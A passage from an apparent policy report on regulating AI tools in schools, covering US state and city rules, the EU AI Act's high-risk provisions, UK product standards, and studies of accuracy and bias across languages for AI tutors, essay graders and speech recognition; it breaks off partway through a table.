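The Department's figures are less favourable to the delay. It put the savings at $2.8 billion over ten years, but said it was unable to quantify what people with disabilities would lose. Yet its 2024 analysis had already estimated the effect of dates one year later. These are annual averages over ten years, at a 7% discount rate:

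| | Original dates | One year later | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $5.03 billion | $4.51 billion | −$0.52 billion |
| Costs | $3.52 billion | $3.25 billion | −$0.27 billion |
| Net benefit | $1.51 billion | $1.26 billion | −$0.25 billion |

By those estimates, the public loses about twice as much from the delay as public bodies save. The Department now argues that the original estimate was too optimistic, because many bodies would have missed the first deadline anyway and the benefits would have come late. That is plausible, but a survey of 60 members is thin evidence for it. In 2024 the Department estimated that costs would stay below 1% of revenue for nearly every type of public body.

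The cost objection is strongest for old material, such as thousands of scanned PDFs that nobody has time to fix, and much weaker for AI tutors. Districts are buying most of these products now, and a vendor that labels its microphone button fixes it for every customer. Every year without a standard adds to the material that schools will have to repair, yet the Department also counted the growing volume of AI-generated school content, much of it possibly inaccessible, as a reason to wait.

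A district that signs a three-year contract for an AI tutor in January 2027 will still be using it after both deadlines, if the dates don't change. Requiring WCAG 2.1 AA in that contract from the start would be sensible.

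## State and district rules

States run American schools, so their legislatures could require the bias tests and error rates that the US Department of Education has declined to require, but they have mostly asked for less. Most states have published guidance, and several require districts to adopt an AI policy but let them decide what it contains. A district can therefore meet the requirement with a policy that leaves out English learners, which would do little to help them.

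### How many states have acted

By June 2026, 37 states and Puerto Rico had official guidance on AI in schools, according to *AI State Policies* (2026), a directory kept by Playlab, which makes classroom AI tools. The New Mexico Legislature's *AI in K-12 Education* (2026) gave a similar figure in May, "more than 35". Langreo reported that in a 2025 survey of state technology officials, 40% said their state had issued guidance on AI, up from 2% two years earlier.

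Laws are harder to count. The New Mexico briefing lists 24 states that have enacted AI laws or resolutions since 2025, but resolutions usually aren't binding. An Education Week tally reported by Langreo found at least 11 states with a comprehensive policy on AI in schools. MultiState (2026) counts 134 bills introduced in 31 states in 2026. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed 71 in 27 states in June, probably fewer because it covers only bills on classroom instruction.

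Fewer states, but at least five, require every district to adopt an AI policy. The Education Commission of the States (2026) lists Arkansas, Ohio and Tennessee. Idaho published a framework in August under a 2026 law and expects districts to adopt policies that match it, according to Playlab. Oklahoma's districts need a written policy before the 2027–28 school year, according to Working Educators.

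### Ohio's duty to have a policy

Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Artificial intelligence policy* (2025), every school district, charter school and STEM school had to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026. The state education department first had to write a model policy addressing appropriate use by students and staff. The law has no requirements for the content of local policies, so a school board could comply by adopting the single sentence "Teachers decide when pupils may use AI". Boards don't have to send their policies to the state, and the section has no penalty for missing the deadline.

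The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI in Education* (2025) is a five-page model policy, with blanks for the district's name, that boards may adopt instead of writing their own. It is fairly useful on disability. Districts that adopt it must consider accessibility when they evaluate a tool, vendors must comply with accessibility law, and the group that advises on AI should include special education staff. It doesn't mention English learners or translation.

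On accuracy, the model policy instructs users to "critically analyze AI output". It requires districts to vet AI systems against "rigorous standards" for encryption and access to data, but doesn't require anyone to check whether an AI tutor's answers are right, so a district could approve a secure tool that teaches long division incorrectly.

Two smaller provisions would help poorer pupils and English learners. No assignment may require a tool that the district can't provide, so a pupil whose parents won't pay for a chatbot isn't at a disadvantage. The model's definition of generative AI also leaves out ordinary spelling and grammar suggestions, so a pupil still learning English can fix her verb endings in a word processor without breaking the rules on generative AI.

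*Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026), from the law firm KJK, warns that adopting the state's model policy makes a district compliant but not safe, and that the gap is widest in special education. This seems right, because the model policy only suggests that districts review their special education policies, while the duties in IDEA apply whatever a board adopts.

### Illinois's duty to write guidance

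The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0399* required the State Board of Education, rather than districts, to publish guidance on nine subjects by 1 July 2026. The subjects include evaluating bias, making AI accessible to all students, and strategies for supporting English learners and students with disabilities, but not whether a tool's answers are correct. The Board also had to cover "unintentional and disparate biases against special populations" in AI products.

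Unlike Ohio's law, Illinois's law specifies content, but only for advisory guidance. The Illinois State Board of Education released the guidance, which is about 400 pages long, on 9 July. Its announcement, *ISBE Releases Statewide Guidance on Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2026), states that the guidance "does not create statewide mandates for classroom AI use", so districts do not have to follow it.

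State guidance offers districts better advice on English learners than anything the federal government has published since 2025. The Illinois State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2026) warns of "translation drift" (a change of tone or sense) and recommends that pupils restate AI-assisted text in their own words, aloud if they prefer. It also recommends that a person review all AI-assisted messages to families for accuracy. The Board doesn't specify that the reviewer must be able to read the message's language, although the withdrawn federal footnote on machine translation did, at least for essential information.

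The Board says teachers should not treat writing that "sounds different" as suspicious, and should talk to the pupil and look at evidence before alleging dishonesty. In its section on learning disabilities, the Board adds that schools should not use AI detectors as decisive proof. Applying this advice to all pupils would clear most of the falsely accused English learners in the earlier detector example. According to Playlab's directory, Hawaii recommends against using detectors to check for plagiarism at all.

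The Board also describes a test that teachers can run before using a tool in class. They enter six to ten prompts that reflect their own pupils' names, dialects and languages, then look for stereotypes, harsher tone and confident errors. The test takes little effort and would catch a tool that fails constantly, but it would often miss one that fails one time in ten. With such a tool, ten prompts would show no failure in 35% of tests (0.9¹⁰), and six prompts would show none in 53%. Ten good answers in Polish are some evidence that a tool works in Polish, but not enough to show that it is safe to rely on.

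One of the Board's worked examples comes closer to a real standard. In it, an imaginary maths chatbot scores 1 out of 4 on bias and equity, partly because it may be less accurate for multilingual learners. To raise the score to 2 or 3, the district would have to require test results for several languages and for accessibility, and monitor whether errors affect some groups more than others. But the example sets no maximum error rate, so a vendor could meet the testing requirement with very poor results.

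The guidance keeps ideas that the federal government has dropped. It advises districts to confirm that a practice does not create disparate impacts before expanding it, and to have an appeal process. The Board also recommends OCR's document on AI bias, which is now withdrawn. Douglas (2026), the state's special education director, recommended the same document in a February letter telling districts to review their AI procedures to protect the rights of pupils with IEPs. The examples in the OCR document can still help Illinois principals, although OCR no longer endorses them.

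The guidance itself shows that human review can miss errors. The Board's staff produced the first drafts mainly with ChatGPT and also used Claude and Gemini, according to a note quoted by Capitol News Illinois. The published version prints one question twice in its opening list, with two different answers. A more serious error is in its description of a "National Policy Framework". The description gives the five principles of the Biden administration's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which cover safe systems, discrimination, privacy, notice and human alternatives, but the link leads to the Trump administration's March 2026 recommendations to Congress. The text doesn't show whether software or a person made this mistake, but an expert panel and the Board's own reviewers missed it, and teachers checking AI-assisted worksheets will miss errors too.

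### Laws on what a tool may do

A few states regulate the use of AI directly. According to the Education Commission of the States, Arkansas's 2025 law requires public bodies, including school districts, to have a policy that defines the authorised uses of AI and requires an authorised human employee to make any final decision. Because the law specifies what the policy must contain, the hypothetical one-sentence Ohio policy would not comply in Arkansas.

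The Arkansas rule would help an accused pupil less than it seems to. In OCR's first example, a teacher failed two English learners because of a detector's result and a principal upheld the teacher's decision, so humans made both decisions. The rule helps only if the person who decides has other evidence and is willing to disagree with the software.

Illinois has a firmer rule, but it protects teachers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0565*, which the governor signed on 10 July 2026, covers teacher evaluations. Evaluators may not use AI to assign a score or rating for any part of an evaluation, but they may use it to help with administrative tasks, according to LegiScan's *IL SB2909* (2026). Two law firms give different start dates for the rule, 1 January 2027 in Franczek's *New Artificial Intelligence Developments for Illinois Schools* (2026) and 1 July 2027 in F3 Law's *Illinois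 AI Guidance for PreK-12 Schools* (2026).

Illinois law will soon prohibit principals from letting software rate a teacher's lesson, but the legislature did not include a similar ban for pupils in its law on AI guidance. A teacher who lets software mark 30 essays will only be departing from guidance. The difference is probably due in part to teachers having a union to press for such a law.

These are rules about use. None of them sets a level of performance that a tool must reach, in English or any other language.

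### New York City's ban and its exemptions

On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a ban on pupils from preschool through eighth grade using generative AI in school during the 2026–27 school year. The ban affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the system's enrolment (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). Los Angeles, the second-largest district, announced its own restrictions within days.

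New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* sets out a policy on software that uses "student-facing generative AI". Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. Staff may not use AI for grading, for monitoring behaviour, or for decisions on placement, promotion and graduation, whatever the pupil's age. The grading ban addresses bias in AI essay graders more completely than any of the federal or UNESCO texts. It also removes the need to measure that bias, since an inspector only has to find out whether a teacher used an AI grader.

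The policy does not apply to assistive technology that a pupil receives through an IEP or a 504 plan. The team that writes the plan decides what the pupil needs, and the city acknowledges that it must by law provide whatever the plan requires. The exemption for English learners is less specific. They "will continue to have access to other necessary tools", but the policy does not define "necessary", list any tools, mention translation software or specify who decides what is necessary.

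Suppose a fifth-grader with dyslexia and another who arrived from Bangladesh in August both struggle with a science text. The first pupil's IEP lists a program that reads the text aloud and simplifies it. Her teacher can cite the IEP, and her parents can enforce it. The second pupil uses a chatbot that explains the text in Bengali. The city promises to keep tools that a pupil requires "to meaningfully access instruction", which could well cover him. But the chatbot is plainly student-facing generative AI, so a cautious principal might switch it off, and his parents would have no IEP to enforce. They could argue that the Equal Educational Opportunities Act requires the school to help him overcome the language barrier, but the school could choose to provide a bilingual aide or a printed glossary instead of the chatbot.

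The exemption also leaves out children whose disability the school hasn't yet identified. A pupil waiting months for an evaluation has no IEP, so she depends on the same vague promise of necessary tools. But the policy mentions other accessibility tools that support pupils "outside of mandates", which should let a sympathetic principal help her.

The ban doesn't cover machine translation of letters to parents because staff use it, not pupils. According to a press release by The Advocacy Circle (2026), which is a weak source, the city's earlier guidance from March 2026 required qualified people to review translations. The September policy does not repeat this rule. It holds staff responsible for the "quality, accuracy, and appropriateness" of what they produce with AI, but a teacher who can't read Bengali can't check a Bengali translation.

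A ban protects young English learners from an AI tutor that works worse in their language than in English, and the city doesn't have to prove how much worse. But a pupil may lose explanations in Bengali that were right nine times out of ten and have nothing in Bengali to replace them. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how accurate the tool was and who else could have helped the pupil, and the city had measured neither. It reviews software only for privacy and security, and says it wants to build the capacity to evaluate bias, equity and effectiveness.

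High schools may apply to pilot five approved products, mostly for less than an hour a week. The published selection criteria include privacy approval and whether pupils do their own thinking, but not accuracy or performance in other languages. The city is still writing an evaluation plan for the pilots, so it could include accuracy and language performance there.

Enforcement was unclear when the policy began. According to Chalkbeat's *What to know about NYC's new AI ban and screen time limits* (2026), officials admitted having little data on how much AI schools were using, and said they were disabling AI features in 38 programs but did not name the programs. A bilingual teacher would have had trouble finding out whether a translation feature she relied on would be disabled. An advisory coalition is due to recommend changes in April 2027.

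### The five questions applied

| | Ohio's policy law | Illinois's guidance law | New York City's policy | Illinois's law on rating teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Districts, charter and STEM schools | The State Board of Education | City schools, staff and contracted programmes | People who evaluate teachers |
| To do what | Adopt an AI policy | Publish guidance on nine subjects | Keep generative AI from pupils through eighth grade; not grade with AI | Not let AI assign scores or ratings |
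| Measured how | Whether a policy exists | Whether the guidance covers the subjects | Whether a pupil or grader used it | Whether AI produced a rating |
| Checked by whom | Nobody named | Nobody named | Central software review; parents can complain | Probably the teacher and her union |
| Consequence | None stated | None stated | None stated | Probably a challenge to the rating |

Violations of the two bans would be the easiest to notice. New York's ban is also the easiest to drop, because the chancellor can revise a district policy without the legislature. Ohio's law is harder to repeal, but it requires so little that repealing it would have little effect on classrooms.

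### Unequal implementation

Most of this guidance depends on teachers being able to spot a bad answer, and they have had unequal chances to learn how. In autumn 2024, the research institute RAND surveyed a nationally representative panel of US school districts and found that 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts. The overall share had been 23% a year earlier, so training was spreading quickly and the gap may since have narrowed. District leaders reported these figures, which count any training, regardless of length.

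In Illinois, 58% of educators used AI to plan lessons, and roughly a quarter said they had no AI training, according to survey results reported by OVR News. Some educators were therefore probably using AI without training when the state published its guidance.

High-poverty districts also tend to enrol more English learners. If Illinois's ten-prompt test takes a trained, bilingual teacher half an hour, a suburban school with two such teachers can run it on every tool it buys. A poorer district that needs the test in six languages may have nobody to run it in four of them, so its pupils would get less protection from the same guidance even though they need it more.

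### Turning guidance into contract terms

A district can avoid some of that problem by making the vendor responsible. Ohio's model policy requires vendors to comply with the district's standards as well as with "state and federal law for data protection, ethical use, and accessibility", so an Ohio district can adopt an accuracy standard and attach it to the contract. Illinois advises districts to check the evidence for a product before buying it, and to settle "who owns what, for how long, and how will data be used". Districts still lack good models for the rest of the buying process. The association of state education technology directors has a procurement guide, but one of its officials conceded to Langreo that buyers may need to ask further questions specific to AI.

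The best-known contract language so far covers privacy and safety. In September 2026 the American Federation of Teachers published a rider that districts can add to existing contracts, and Microsoft agreed to it. *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* (Keierleber) describes the terms. The vendor may not train AI models on pupils' or teachers' data or offer companion chatbots that foster emotional attachment, and it must report a data breach within 72 hours. If the vendor breaks the terms, the district can end the contract and seek damages.

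The rider does better on the five questions than any state law in the table because it names a party, sets a number of hours and specifies a remedy. Anthropic has since accepted it too, and about two dozen districts have told Microsoft they are interested. None of the terms Keierleber describes concerns wrong answers or other languages. Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn parent who campaigned for the city's ban, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" that ignored the effects of AI on learning.

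The same form would work for accuracy. A district buying an AI tutor could add this clause:

> The Vendor warrants that the Tutor will answer at least 95% of the District's test questions correctly in English and in each language listed in Schedule A. The test will contain 200 questions per language. The District may repeat it each term and after any change to the underlying model. If the Tutor scores below 95% in a language, the Vendor has 30 days to correct the Tutor. If the Tutor then fails a second test, the District may withhold 20% of the annual fee or end this agreement without penalty.

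With 200 questions, a tutor that is right 97% of the time would pass about 96% of such tests. One that is right 93% of the time would pass about one in six, and one that is right 90% of the time would pass about 1%, so the clause screens out bad tutors more reliably than mediocre ones. The right to test again after a model change matters because vendors often replace their models, sometimes during a school year. The district would also need to keep its questions secret, or the vendor could tune the tutor to them.

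A free product has no contract that could include such a requirement. New York City addresses this by forbidding schools to accept free software that would otherwise cost money. Ohio's model policy bans any tool the district hasn't approved.

Bargaining power is the larger obstacle. Keierleber reports that Google told districts that opted out of its AI features that their pupils would lose access to its search engine. Los Angeles, the country's second-largest district, was among those in the dispute. A district with 400 pupils has less leverage and is unlikely to win a 20% fee reduction alone. Illinois districts already use a shared data privacy agreement, so each district doesn't have to negotiate its own. A state could add a language schedule to a similar agreement, run the test once and let every district rely on the result.

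### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. EducationCounsel's *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (2025) explains that the order cannot cancel those laws itself. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to identify objectionable laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. Agencies must also consider whether they can deny competitive grants to states with conflicting laws.

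The order also called for a draft federal law that would override conflicting state laws, but the draft must exempt state laws on "child safety protections". EducationCounsel reads this exemption as an opportunity for states to keep regulating AI in an area close to education. However, the exemption applies only to the draft recommended to Congress, so it does not stop the task force from suing over a law that a state regards as protecting children.

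A state ban on companion chatbots for pupils would easily fit the order's child-safety exemption, and a statewide version of New York City's rule probably would too. Ohio's law hardly needs the exemption, because it regulates school boards, not AI companies. A law requiring every vendor to publish its tutor's error rate in Vietnamese would be more open to challenge under the order. Most people would not consider a tutor's mistake about fractions a danger to children, and the order singles out laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

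The order also exempts state governments' own procurement and use of AI from the recommendation, and public school districts are arms of the state for most purposes. A state that wants proof of accuracy in each language would therefore take less legal risk by requiring it in school purchasing contracts than by requiring it of all vendors.

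## Accuracy standards and measured performance across languages

A district can write an accuracy standard into a single purchasing contract, but a law has to work for thousands of schools and for tools that do different jobs. It would have to define a correct result, a test, a minimum score, the groups of pupils for whom a tool must reach that score, who checks, and the consequence for failing. None of the American or UNESCO texts includes all of these. The European Union's AI Act comes closest because it makes accuracy a legal duty for some education tools. However, it sets no minimum score, and the duty does not apply until 2 December 2027.

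### How an average hides a failing group

Suppose a state requires AI tutors to answer at least 90% of pupils' questions correctly. A district has 9,000 fluent English speakers and 1,000 English learners, and each pupil asks one question:

| | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy | Meets 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent speakers | 9,000 | 8,550 | 95% | Yes |
| English learners | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | No |
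| All pupils | 10,000 | 9,350 | 93.5% | Yes |

The tutor passes comfortably if the rule applies to average accuracy, but fails if it applies to each group, because English learners are four times as likely to receive a wrong answer.

The average depends very little on the smaller group. The tutor could be only 45% accurate for English learners and still average 90%. The vendor also has little reason to improve the tutor for this group, since one extra point of accuracy for fluent speakers raises the average as much as nine extra points for English learners.

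Under a standard based on average accuracy, the same software can also pass in one district and fail in another. In a district where 40% of pupils are English learners, this tutor would average 89% and fail, although it is no less accurate for either English learners or other pupils there.

A state could instead limit the accuracy gap between groups to, say, five percentage points. That would be risky on its own, because a tutor that is right only 80% of the time for every group would meet the limit. Setting a minimum accuracy for each group avoids this problem.

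### What small samples do to the verdict

A district has to estimate the true rates. If it tests the tutor on a random sample of 100 pupils' questions, only about ten will come from English learners. A tutor that is right 80% of the time will get at least nine of those ten right in 38% of such tests, so it would often appear to meet the standard. The district therefore needs a separate, larger sample for each group.

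| Questions from English learners | Chance that an 80% tutor scores 90% or more | Chance that a 92% tutor scores below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21% | 21% |
| 50 | 5% | 21% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 18% |
| 200 | Under 0.1% | 12% |

Two hundred questions are plenty for catching the bad tutor, but they still fail a slightly-better-than-required one about one time in eight.

The rule also has to specify who bears the risk of an unlucky sample. A state could require the vendor to show, with 95% confidence, that the tutor's true accuracy rate is above 90%. The tutor would then need at least 188 right answers out of 200. With 20 questions, even a perfect score wouldn't be enough, because a tutor that is right exactly 90% of the time answers all 20 correctly about 12% of the time. A perfect score would meet the standard only on a test of at least 29 questions.

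A district with six Tigrinya speakers can still test an AI tutor properly in Tigrinya, since it can write as many questions as it needs. Essay graders and speech recognition are harder to test because the tests require essays and recordings from real learners. A small district would have to pool these with other districts.

### Which education tools the EU treats as high-risk

The AI Act applies directly in every EU country. It has banned software that infers pupils' emotions since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Its accuracy duties cover only "high-risk" uses, which Annex III of the Act lists. According to the wording in a presentation published by Media & Learning (2026), the education entries are admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, deciding what level of education someone can reach, and detecting cheating during tests. The European Commission's *Education and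 vocational training* gives examples:

| Tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Grades tests that count towards a final mark | Yes |
| Tutor whose reports teachers use when deciding grades | Yes |
| Places pupils in beginner or advanced classes | Yes |
| Recommends placements for pupils with special needs | Yes |
| Watches for cheating during an exam | Yes |
| Gives feedback on pronunciation that only the pupil uses | No |
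| Language app that a pupil chooses for herself, with no certificate | No |
| Checks homework for plagiarism | No |
| Translates documents attached to an application | Exempt, as a preparatory task |

An AI tutor that only explains fractions would probably not be high-risk, so the Act's accuracy duty would not cover one of the most common uses of AI in schools. The Commission places a learning companion for autistic and dyslexic pupils outside the high-risk list, even though it adapts their lessons and informs their teachers, because nobody uses it for grades. A school could still argue that a tutor which marks each answer and then picks the next exercise is high-risk, because the entry on learning outcomes includes cases where those outcomes "steer the learning process".

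The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, are meant to help companies and regulators decide which AI systems are high-risk. They aren't binding, but national authorities are expected to follow them, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the EU AI Act means.

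A company can also claim an exemption if its tool does only a narrow or preparatory task. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that the company must then publish a self-assessment and register the tool, and that regulators can penalise a wrong classification. Tools that profile people do not qualify for the exemption.

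In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system is exempt if a human supervisor already suspects a pupil of cheating in an online test and asks the system to confirm it. This exemption seems too generous, because a false confirmation could harm the pupil as much as a false alarm, and a supervisor who is already suspicious is unlikely to question it.

### What the Act requires on accuracy and bias

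Providers of high-risk education tools must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, which Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists as Articles 8 to 15. Four of the duties matter most here:

- Under Article 15, the tool must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently, and its instructions must state how accurate it is and by what measure.
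- Under Article 9, the provider must test it against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand.
- Under Article 10, the data used to train and test it must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must look for biases that could lead to discrimination.
- Under Article 13, the instructions must describe its performance for particular groups "when appropriate".

None of these contains a number. If the tool in the earlier example were an essay grader, its vendor could choose a 90% threshold for all pupils together, measure 93.5% and print that figure in the instructions. It could argue that separate figures for English learners were not "appropriate". Withholding them from a regulator would be harder, because the Act's annex on technical documentation requires degrees of accuracy for the groups the tool is intended to be used on, whether or not the provider considers them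 "appropriate". A regulator might therefore see the 80% figure when the school that bought the grader did not.

The regulator could then decide that 80% is not an appropriate level of accuracy for pupils whose grades depend on it. This power is much stronger than anything in UNESCO's demands on providers, but nobody can tell in advance what level the regulator would accept, so a vendor at 88% wouldn't know whether it was breaking the law.

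Testing an AI tool for bias can raise a legal problem, since a company may need sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find out whether the tool treats groups differently. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, widened the legal basis for using data this way, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Checks, fines and the postponement

Providers of education tools do the main check themselves before putting a product on the market, and no outside body has to test it. National market surveillance authorities can later ask for the documentation, order corrections or have the tool withdrawn. Schools must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the tool, make sure the data they enter are relevant, monitor how the tool works and keep its logs.

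Manganello, Nico and colleagues, researchers in Italy, argue that schools and universities lack systematic tools for showing that AI assessment is valid and fair. Schools need to be able to measure an AI grader's errors to oversee it well, regardless of what the law requires.

A provider that breaches the high-risk duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower of the two is the limit, so a tutoring firm with a turnover of €4 million would pay at most €120,000. Each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so a state school may face no fine. A pupil's family can complain to the authority. If a high-risk system's output leads to a decision that significantly affects the pupil, the family can also ask the school to explain the system's role.

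None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027 for education and the other uses in Annex III. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the Omnibus was published on 24 July and came into force on 27 July. Providers therefore learned of the final text nine days before the original deadline.

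According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Act also has a grace period for tools already on the market, which the Omnibus clarified. In general, such a tool comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly after those duties start. This could matter a lot for products built on language models. If a vendor launches an essay grader in November 2027 and replaces the underlying model a year later, the vendor has an incentive to argue that the change was not significant, even if the new model marks essays quite differently.

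### The missing technical standards

The EU leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which a joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The committee was still drafting when Chumachenko and colleagues reviewed the field in late 2025. By then, a brief from the EU's research service had counted 37 standards activities related to the Act. The slow drafting was one reason for the postponement.

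Finished standards may not set an acceptable error rate either. They have to serve hospitals, banks and employers as well as schools, so they are more likely to cover how to measure and report accuracy than how many essays an AI grader may mark wrongly. An education ministry or regulator would probably still have to set that limit.

### The UK's product standards

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), updated on 19 January, is written specifically for classroom AI and sets out what products "should" do. Suppliers should test with "a diverse and realistic range of potential users" and test again before releasing a new version. The product "should consistently perform as intended", and suppliers should have robust and transparent evidence for their claims.

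This covers ordinary tutors, which the EU's list mostly leaves out. The standards also discourage products from showing "unjustified confidence", which is sensible because software can sound fluent when it is wrong. But they set no error rate and don't require results for each group, so the vendor in the worked example could support its claim of 93.5% with excellent evidence without ever mentioning the 80%.

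Language comes up mainly in the rules on harmful content, under which filters should work in several languages. A tutor that blocked insults in Polish would meet that demand even if it taught fractions badly in that language.

The standards are guidance, but the laws they refer to, including the Equality Act 2010, are binding. The Department is still working out what the standards mean in practice. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites imagined examples of products and conversations that illustrate them.

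### Tutoring in other languages

If a regulator did choose a number, could current tools reach it in every language? The broadest test of teaching skills comes from Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education*. They tested six models in English and six other languages, with 1,000 items for most tasks and 200 for tutoring. In the tutoring task, a model had to help a simulated pupil, played by a weaker model, to correct a mistake without giving away the answer. These are the scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model overall, with instructions in English:

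| Task | English | Hindi | Ukrainian | Czech | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a pupil's misconception | 97.6% | 94.5% | 95.7% | 96.9% | 95.2% |
| Choose the right feedback | 53.4% | 48.7% | 50.3% | 49.9% | 45.2% |
| Tutor a simulated pupil | 94.7% | 90.5% | 91.2% | 43.8% | 50.1% |

In actual tutoring, the model's score fell by nearly half from English to Telugu. Much of the drop came from giving the answer away, which happened in about 40% of the Telugu conversations and under 3% of the English ones. A standard that counted only correct statements would miss this problem, because an answer given away too early is still correct. A district that tested only misconceptions would also miss most of the drop, because the model did almost as well on them in Telugu as in English.

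The Czech result also shows that performance in a language is hard to guess. Telugu has very little text online, which probably explains some of its poor scores, but tutoring was even worse in Czech and fine in Ukrainian, a related language. Gupta and colleagues read the Czech conversations and found that the style kept switching distractingly between formal and informal.

The tutoring figures partly depend on the simulated pupil, which may have been weak in Czech and Telugu. Machine translation adds some noise to the results for the other tasks. All six models are several generations old, so 50% is a poor estimate of how a current model would do in Telugu. The study is more useful as evidence that results in one task or language don't carry over to another.

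In another simulation, English hints helped much more than hints in the language of the problem in four languages, but only when the simulated pupils' instructions were also in English. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models acting as pupils on 250 maths problems in 11 languages, with hints written by a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. In Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai, English hints improved the pupils' accuracy by an average of 40% when the pupils' instructions were in English, compared with 12% when the tutor worked entirely in the language of the problem. When the instructions were in the language of the problem, the improvements were 20% and 18%.

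This is weak evidence about children. The simulated pupils, unlike a nine-year-old who has just arrived from Hyderabad, had learned from far more English than Telugu. A ministry should not use this evidence to drop the home-language requirement from a contract.

### When a tutor knows the pupil's first language

An AI tutor can also treat English learners differently even when the whole conversation is in English. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as maths, physics and chemistry tutors for the same simulated pupil. Only the description of the pupil given to the tutor changed, for example whether English was her first language. Another model scored the teaching, including whether the tutor identified mistakes and suggested a useful next step.

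The difference between groups was measured on a scale where 0 means that neither group got consistently better scores and 1 means that one group always did. A difference of 0.10 was considered large enough to matter. First language and immigration produced the largest gaps, mostly in physics. The first-language gap was 0.28 for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.21 for GPT-5-mini.

Models that were better at tutoring were not fairer. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest tutor, was the most consistent when given the pupil's background directly, but it was much less consistent when the only clue was a name. Extra training in how to teach doubled one model's first-language gap in maths, from 0.07 to 0.14.

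These figures are averages that ignore direction, so they show that treatment differed but not which group got better teaching. Chance alone would also push such an average above zero, and GPT-5-mini was tested on only 150 physics questions. Even so, a school can fairly easily avoid some of the risk by not telling the tutor a pupil's first language unless the task requires it, as translation does.

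### Essay scoring by first language

The EU lists AI essay graders as high-risk when their marks count. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 27B model, further trained on 480 marked essays, on 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. The model put 77.8% of the essays in the same band (low, medium or high) as the human markers did.

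Reporting that figure by first language would not reveal much, since it ranged only from 75.6% to 79.8%. The problem appears when essays are also divided by the band that human markers gave them:

| First language | All essays | Medium band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 76.5% | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| Japanese | 79.1% | 91.9% | 51.6% |

The grader's overall agreement with human markers was higher for Japanese speakers than for German speakers, yet it marked down almost half of the Japanese speakers' best essays. It tended to score German speakers higher than others in the same band and Japanese speakers lower. As a result, its scores matched the human markers' more often on strong essays by German speakers and ordinary essays by Japanese speakers, which offset its errors on other essays in the overall figures. The grader would meet a rule requiring 75% agreement for each of the 11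 first languages.

The grader was not necessarily unfair. The public data contain only the three bands, so essays by German speakers in the high band may have been better than those by Japanese speakers in the same band. The grader may also have been responding to features of style unrelated to quality. Gayed could not distinguish between these explanations, but ruled out the possibility that the grader favoured language groups with more essays in its training data. That data included 56 essays by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet the grader tended to score Korean speakers low and Spanish speakers high.

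Dividing the data this finely leaves small samples. Only 15 German essays were in the low band, and the grader agreed with the human markers on three of them. The true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 45%, so the reported 20% is nearly useless for judging the grader on such essays.

Average accuracy has improved more clearly than fairness in newer models. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-3 scored 0.39 without special training, and Gayed's grader scored 0.70 on the same essays. But an earlier study found that GPT-3.5 was too generous to German speakers, which suggests that the pattern is not limited to one model.

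All these essays were in English. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) points out that smaller languages have few commercial graders to test and few human markers to compare them with.

### Speech recognition for learners

Speech recognition gives the best evidence on whether newer models have narrowed the gaps. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken. Kellert, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate WER*, compared six systems on seven online Spanish lessons, about three and a half hours in all. The learners were English speakers, and both they and their teachers switched between the two languages. Four of the systems show the pattern:

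| System | Teachers | Learners | Gap in points | Learners' rate divided by teachers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI, 2023) | 28.2% | 50.9% | 22.7 | 1.8 |
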